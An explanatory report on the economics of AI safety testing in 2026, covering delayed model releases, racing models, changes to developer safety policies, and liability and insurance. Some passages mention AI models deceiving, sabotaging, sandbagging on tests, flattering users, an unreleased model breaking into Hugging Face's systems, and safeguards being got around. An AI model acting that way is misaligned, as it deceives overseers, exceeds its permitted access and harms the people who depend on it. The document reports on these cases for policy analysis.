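### What developers test before a release

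Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April, runs to about 245 pages. In some safety tests, Anthropic checked whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computers, or greatly speed up AI research. It ran more tests for deception, sabotage and cover-ups by the model itself. It also checked whether the model was doing badly on purpose or had recognized that it was taking a test. For some weapons tests, Anthropic used a version without safeguards, which shows what a user could do after getting around them.

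Outside groups, including government bodies, ran their own tests. Before letting its staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems, which it had never done before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Government, private and in-house testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

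Hurried tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Anthropic originally promised to test its models every three months. In a review of its first year under that promise, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping its best answer. Without these techniques, a model can look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

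OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous abilities. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and during development for one that reaches "Critical". It sets no length for safety reviews. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4.

Careful testing sometimes saves a developer time. If OpenAI had tested its GPT-4o update for flattery, for example, it might not have had to withdraw it. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. Better containment would have taken time beforehand, but perhaps less than the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety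 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives a second reason for the changes, which is that OpenAI found its next system, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

### Why a few weeks matter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 by November. Suppose a model is a developer's best for 13 weeks until its successor arrives. If six extra weeks of testing delayed the model but not its successor, the developer would lose nearly half of that period. If the successor were also delayed by six weeks, the developer would still get the full 13 weeks of sales, but against stronger competition.

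One release can change which developer is ahead. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at 69.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5%. Anthropic's next-best model scored 62.3%, so delaying Fable 5.2 would have left the company behind OpenAI on this test. Customers also pay more for the best model. Anthropic launched the model class that includes Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its previous top line.

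### Three releases held back in 2026

Between April and July 2026, safety concerns held back the strongest models of both leading developers.

| Model | Who decided | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Nine weeks until the public could use a model of its class | Skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws |
| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | Off sale from 12 June to 1 July | A reported way around its safeguards |
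| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About two weeks, to 9 July | Abilities similar to those of Mythos |

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organizations that maintain important software, about 50 at first, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. It states in a footnote to the system card that its own safety policy did not require it to restrict the release.

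Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, for security flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

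Finding a flaw protects people only once it is fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Across all severities, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. It also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

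In its May update, Anthropic had explained the low number partly by saying that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get to fix a flaw, and that its count probably missed some fixes. It also conceded that there was a real bottleneck, as some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies fixing their own code probably did better, so the open-source figures understate what the limited release achieved.

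The head start was also short. By late June, 11 weeks after the announcement, OpenAI had a model that a source described to Axios as having "Mythos-like" capability. How much the public gained from Anthropic's restraint therefore depends mostly on how many flaws its partners fixed in those weeks, and nobody has published that number.

Anthropic also hasn't said how much revenue it gave up. It gained some publicity in return, and in May it began offering large customers a tool for scanning their own code. The tool ran on a model that was already generally available. In early June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

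### The government intervenes

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the two models. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic later said that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the order prevented very little harm. This account comes from the company that lost its product for nearly three weeks, but the government has not published its own account of the danger, and its letter gave no details.

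*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports industry reactions to the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon. If Girnus is right, publicizing a model's dangers can lead to such an order, and developers may become less willing to do it.

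The loss of sales was probably modest. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most businesses had not yet built anything on the models, which were only three days old. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of Anthropic's yearly revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. But its low estimate of the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These figures are one firm's forecasts and don't measure actual losses.

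A short suspension can cost a developer little directly. The invented developer from the discussion of classifiers has revenue of $2 billion a year, and its strongest model adds $100 million a year to profit. Nineteen days without that model would cost it about $5 million. If the interruption persuaded 1% of its customers to leave, it would also lose $20 million of revenue each year.

GPT-5.6 was different because the government acted before the launch. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to the request but told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model"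 for releases.

It isn't clear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without approval. A White House official said OpenAI didn't need approval because an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Fable 5 was off the market that month, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order.

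The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its talks with the administration. No one has published an estimate of what the wait cost. It probably cost OpenAI less than it would have in a different month, because its main rival's best model was off sale for the first week. But Meta and SpaceX's AI business both released updated models in the week GPT-5.6 came out.

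David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that such restrictions risk America's lead in AI (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). A single two-week delay seems too short to lose that lead, but a government that asks for two weeks on every release could use up a good part of each model's useful life.

### Two developers in a race

A developer may skip a test even if it would like everyone to run it. Suppose two developers have equally good models ready, and each will make $500 million in profit this year if both launch on the same day. Six weeks of thorough testing costs $20 million. If one developer launches six weeks before the other, it takes $150 million of the other's profit.

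Accidents also matter to both. An accident with either model would damage customers' trust in AI generally, so each untested model brings each developer an expected loss of $30 million. One developer's profit then depends on both choices:

| | Rival tests | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $480 million | $300 million |
| Developer launches at once | $620 million | $440 million |

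Whether the rival tests or launches at once, the developer makes $140 million more by launching at once. Both companies therefore skip the test and make $440 million each, although they would have made $480 million each if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If each untested model exposes people outside the two companies to $200 million of expected harm, the two launches together expose them to $400 million.

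Without the lost sales, testing would be a win-win, because it costs the developer $20 million and saves it $30 million. A developer acting alone would still test if the delay cost less than the $10 million difference. At $25 million in lost sales a week, that allows a test of just under three days. Competition therefore favors short tests, but it need not eliminate testing.

The invented factory's lid, by contrast, leaves it $20,000 a year better off than it would be without one, even if all its rivals fit lids and cut their prices. A law that makes factories look for such measures can therefore let each factory decide whether to adopt them. A developer, however, may already know exactly what the extra six weeks would achieve and still decide against them because of its rival's launch date.

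Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early formal version of this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so choosing more safety can only reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

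How cautious the leader can be depends on its lead, Δ, and on enmity, e, which is how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. If two teams know each other's skill and the leader chooses safety level s, the weaker team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It will want to when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is true when s is above Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety at Δ/e or below. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

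Armstrong and his colleagues also found that having more teams can make a disaster more likely, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's skill. System cards, which report both how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work, could therefore speed up a race by revealing capabilities, though the information about safeguards might calm it.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models what a government could do about such a race. In the model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. If the developers are alike, raising the price of computing power improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster as low as the government likes. But subsidizing one that is only slightly more careful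 than its rivals often makes things worse, so backing the "responsible" company is not a reliable policy. These results come from solving the model numerically for chosen values, and nobody knows which values fit the real industry.

Both models probably overstate the pressure on today's developers. *Racing to the precipice* assumes that the first developer to finish wins everything, but Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly overtaken each other. A company that expects to compete with the same rival again in three months can also reward that rival for being careful.

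### How Anthropic's promises changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, addressed the race among AI developers by committing the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Each major revision since then has loosened some promises and added others.

| Version | Loosened or dropped | Added | Anthropic's reason |
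|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, fewer tests and safeguards fixed in advance | A threshold for models that speed up AI research, reports on abilities and safeguards | Rushed or preset tests can miss risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Defining tests for the next level of danger ahead of time | A threshold for helping states' weapons programs | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
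| 2.2, May 2025 | Security against sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk barely changes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The pause, and top-level security as a promise of its own | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, promises that depend on rivals | One company's restraint may not make the world safer |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Full risk reports for at least 200 staff instead of all regular staff | A trust that helps oversee the company can demand outside review | Some of the information is very sensitive |

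The change to insider security weakened a standard that Anthropic adopted in the same month the change took effect. Anthropic's reason may be sound, but the timing also fits a company reducing a promise to what it could deliver.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy was the most important. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has moved security roughly at RAND's SL4, which would stop most state hackers, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

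Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance group GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let the company relax its rules in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

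They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that an AI model had crossed a threshold, because the finding would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this problem. Under the new policy Anthropic can report a danger and carry on, which weakens that incentive but also makes it easier to release a dangerous model.

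Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. California's SB 53 does little about this, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, and the duty to comply presumably does not cover the RSP's more ambitious goals.

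Some of the new promises are meant to escape the prisoner's dilemma. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to do the work of large research teams, it will delay until it loses that lead or can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model is being careful, it will be as careful as they are. In the two-developer example, this means testing whenever the rival does, so each gets $480 million. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information.

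### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

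The third condition is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards and still meet the condition, and the next developer could reason the same way. If the fourth condition means that OpenAI's safeguards must be more protective than the rival's, it sets a very low minimum when the rival is very careless.

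The clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 policy, under which the company started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under Anthropic's current policy, safeguards mostly start lower and rise if rivals are careful or far behind. In a race against a careless developer, the two approaches could lead to much the same safeguards. OpenAI's clause at least requires a public announcement, which would warn others that standards were slipping. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, so the clause may change.

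ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the whole approach has failed. It says all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. It recommends that the federal government set binding standards and test models before release. Anthropic also says that rules should be compulsory and apply equally to all frontier developers, though Williams and Freund think it should campaign harder for such rules.

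In the two-developer example, testing costs a developer $140 million if the other does not test, but a law requiring both to test would leave each $40 million better off than if neither did. A planning mandate that lets each developer decide how long to test would not have this effect, because each would still have a reason to choose the shorter test. An American law also would not bind the Chinese developers that compete for the same customers. If they used the six weeks to take more than $40 million of profit from each American company, both companies would be worse off than if nobody had tested.

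## Customers, liability and insurance: whether outside pressure makes safety pay

A safety measure that saves a developer nothing in its own operations can still pay if outside pressure turns part of its benefit to others into a return for the developer. Customers might pay more for a safer model, or a court might make the developer pay for the harm an unsafe one does. Disposal rules had this effect on factories by making waste expensive.

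### What users would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, and could also take neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

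Zou divided each feature's effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. By this measure, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training.

Those amounts are probably too high. Nobody in the experiment paid anything, and Zou's estimates leave out the cases in which people refused both plans. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that in March 2026 the median payment Americans would have wanted for giving up AI chatbots for a month was $11.40. The mean was $124.50 because some people value chatbots a great deal, but even so, a typical user seems unlikely to pay almost as much to keep reviewers out of a service as the whole service is worth to them.

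The experiment also concerns privacy, which benefits the buyer, whereas a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who have never used the model. Someone who would pay $11.20 for privacy might pay nothing for the safeguard, especially if they would benefit from it without paying.

Privacy and safety can conflict. A developer that has people read suspicious conversations may catch someone planning an attack, but users in Zou's experiment would pay more to stop human review than for any other change it tested. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model among the reasons for the company's difficult third quarter.

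People seem willing to pay for protection when they can be sure it works. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalized AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to what economic theory recommends, which would be about $3 for a guarantee against a 30% chance of losing $10. People who chose to use the service bid more than the theory predicted. But the label was an absolute guarantee, and no developer can honestly promise that its safeguards will never fail.

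Trust in AI seems to affect whether people will pay for an AI agent more than it affects how much they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey about AI agents in which each one-unit increase in trust in AI was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. If half of the people at one level of trust would pay, this implies that about 60% of those one unit higher would. Among those willing to pay, trust was not clearly related to the amount. This is a correlation, and people who like AI may be more likely both to trust it and to buy it.

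Being the most trusted developer has not won Anthropic most of the market. Among Zou's respondents who ranked both products in each comparison, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, and ChatGPT for 58%. About a third of each product's users were on a paid plan.

Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, since 76% of its users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Some of that gap must come from people who tried Claude because they already trusted it. The survey also asked about trust in general, which could come from accurate or polite answers as easily as from protection against severe risks.

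### What business customers reward

Companies spend far more on AI than individual users do, and in 2026 many of them were worried about how much they were spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a consultant's client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Customers worried about their AI spending will be reluctant to pay extra for safety that mainly protects other people.

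Business customers benefit from agents that don't cheat or delete the wrong files, so developers can charge for that part of safety. But customers also want fewer interruptions. When Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in September, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might pause or stop legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised how much less often its own safeguards would intervene (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic evidently thought that customers would rather hear about convenience, though it was not necessarily advertising weaker protection, since more accurate classifiers can also reduce interruptions.

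The US government, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for restricting military use of its models. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War named Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

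*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It has warned investors that other customers may delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal may have attracted customers who shared Anthropic's objections, but it shows that a safety commitment can cost a developer sales well beyond the use it rules out.

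### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its November share offering on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 deal with risks to the business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length is a poor guide to the danger, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has warned investors about.

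Anthropic tells investors that both safety precautions and inadequate safeguards could cost them money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports the company's warning that it may delay, restrict or never release a model if its tests suggest a problem, and that any of these could weaken its competitive position and customer relations. Anthropic also warns that its models might improve too quickly for its safeguards to keep up, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. Companies seldom attach figures to such warnings, so investors can't tell from them which loss Anthropic expects to be larger.

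An investment analyst would also have trouble saying whether safety pays. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, which implies that safety brings in some business. But it also advises investors to watch for safeguards that delay releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. On this reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research. This fits its decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

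Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to accept lower profits. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. These arrangements make it easier for directors to defend a safety measure that loses money, but they don't make the measure profitable.

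Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus for those other risks. A prospectus is in some ways a planning document, because it makes a company study what could go wrong for its shareholders. But it leaves out harm to outsiders unless that harm would also hurt the company.

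### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

The best-known lawsuits over chatbots concern young people who died by suicide. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. That November, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle the case.

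The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. It introduced parental controls the month after the suit was filed. Reporters and politicians were also pressing both companies, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, but the companies made them quickly and neither had an obvious way to save money by doing so.

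These cases suit the courts because they have an identifiable victim and usually a full record of the conversation. It would be much harder to show that a cyberattack would have failed without a particular model. The attacker might have used several models and ordinary software, and a court might decide that the attacker alone was to blame.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

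The FTC is relying on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. The threat of a deception case gives a developer a good reason to keep its promises, but it could also be a reason to promise less, as could the penalties in California's SB 53.

### How insurance could reward safety

Insurance could give a developer a return on safety spending before anything goes wrong. If a better safeguard cuts the claims an insurer expects to pay by $40 million a year, the insurer can lower the premium by nearly that much and still gain. The developer could then weigh that yearly saving against the cost of the safeguard.

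Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business whose insurer adds one would have to pay for the excluded losses itself, so it has more reason to buy a reliable model or ask the developer to share the loss. A few specialists are trying to sell cover for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance to companies that pass. Its policies mainly cover everyday failures, such as an agent giving a customer false information.

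Insurers can offer much less against disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Congress considered making oil companies liable for up to $10 billion per spill. According to ProgramBusiness' *Hartwig speaks to congressional panel*, the insurance economist Robert Hartwig testified that an offshore operator could normally buy only about $1 billion, or perhaps $1.5 billion, of liability cover. Insurers worldwide collected at most $3 billion a year in energy premiums, so a single $10 billion claim would have exceeded three years of premiums. Hartwig added that insurers find it very hard to price extremely rare and severe disasters.

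*Can insurers pay for the "big one"?* examines whether American property and liability insurers could finance a catastrophe costing around $100 billion. In theory, they can pay the most when each insurer bears a share of the whole industry's losses, but even then they can't pay more than the industry has. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

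A limit on what an insurer pays out also limits the discount it would offer for safety. For example, a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05% prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would expect to save only $500,000 a year, and would offer no larger discount than that.

Very large liabilities can also encourage companies to look for ways to avoid paying. Cheek (1989) argues in *Insurance Issues Associated with Cleaning up Inactive Hazardous Waste Sites* that the potential costs under the Superfund cleanup law were so ruinous and unpredictable that companies and their insurers spent millions trying to shift or evade them. The same law had also made waste prevention more profitable for factories. If AI developers faced unlimited liability, they would probably also spend money on lawyers and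 on moving risky work into companies with few assets.

### Where a developer's losses stop

If an accident does harm H and the developer is worth W, a court can make the developer pay at most the smaller of the two, min(H, W). A measure that lowers the yearly chance of the accident by d therefore saves the developer at most d × min(H, W) a year in expected damages, while the expected harm avoided is d × H a year.

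The table applies this to a hypothetical developer worth $1 trillion. That figure is realistic, since investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion when its shares began trading in November. The calculations assume that each measure halves a risk and that the courts always make the developer pay as much as it can.

| Yearly risk | Cost of halving it | Harm avoided | Damages avoided | Net gain to developer | Net gain to society |
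|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases of harmful advice at $1 million each | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million | +$400 million | +$400 million |
| 1% chance of a $50 billion cyberattack | $100 million | $250 million | $250 million | +$150 million | +$150 million |
| 0.1% chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe | $2 billion | $10 billion | $500 million | −$1.5 billion | +$8 billion |

If courts worked perfectly, the developer would pay for the first two measures without any further rule. It would refuse the third, even though that measure would benefit society most. The limit also removes any financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller, unless the reduction brings the harm below $1 trillion. Reducing the damage from $20 trillion to $5 trillion would save the developer nothing, because the developer would be bankrupt either way.

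Real courts can't always trace harm to its source. If they could trace the cyberattack to the developer only one time in five, halving the risk of the attack would save the developer $50 million, half of what the measure costs. A smaller company also has less to lose, so a developer worth $10 billion would save at most $5 million by halving the risk of the catastrophe, even though its model might be as dangerous as a larger company's.

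Victims might also recover much less than the developer was worth before the accident. Most of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect later, and those could disappear if its customers left. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, but had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers could compete with the victims for whatever was left.

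### Reputation and the right to operate

Damages are only part of what an accident would cost. Customers may leave, and a government may restrict the developer's products or close it down, even if no court finds the developer liable. Suppose these reactions to the $50 billion cyberattack also reduced the invented developer's value by $300 billion. Halving the risk would then save the developer $1.75 billion a year, seven times the harm avoided.

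Both kinds of loss have happened on a smaller scale. BP estimated in 2016 that the Deepwater Horizon spill had cost it $61.6 billion, about 40 times the maximum Hartwig thought an operator could insure. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market before anyone was hurt.

This reply is strong for most accidents. California's law counts an incident as catastrophic at $1 billion of damage, and the largest developers are worth hundreds of times that. They could therefore bear the full cost of many of the incidents the law covers, if courts, customers and governments respond as expected.

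The threat of losing its reputation and right to operate doesn't give the developer more financial reason to prevent the largest catastrophes, because its $1 trillion value already includes both. It can lose no more than that, so halving the risk of the $20 trillion catastrophe is still worth $500 million to it. The people who run the company also have personal reasons to avoid such a disaster, since they and their families would live through it. Those reasons may well influence them, but they don't make the $2 billion measure profitable.

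The public can also react against companies that did not cause an accident. Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could hurt Anthropic's business. Suppose there are five developers, each equally likely to have an accident, and any accident would cost each of them $100 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. A developer that made its own models perfectly safe would remove only a fifth of the risk it faces, and the other four would benefit without paying for it. A careful company therefore has a commercial reason to want strict rules for its rivals.

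A pension fund with 2% of its money in the developer would probably lose far more on the other 98% in a $20 trillion catastrophe, so it has a financial reason to want the $2 billion measure. At Anthropic, though, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so such a fund could ask for the measure but not force the company to adopt it.
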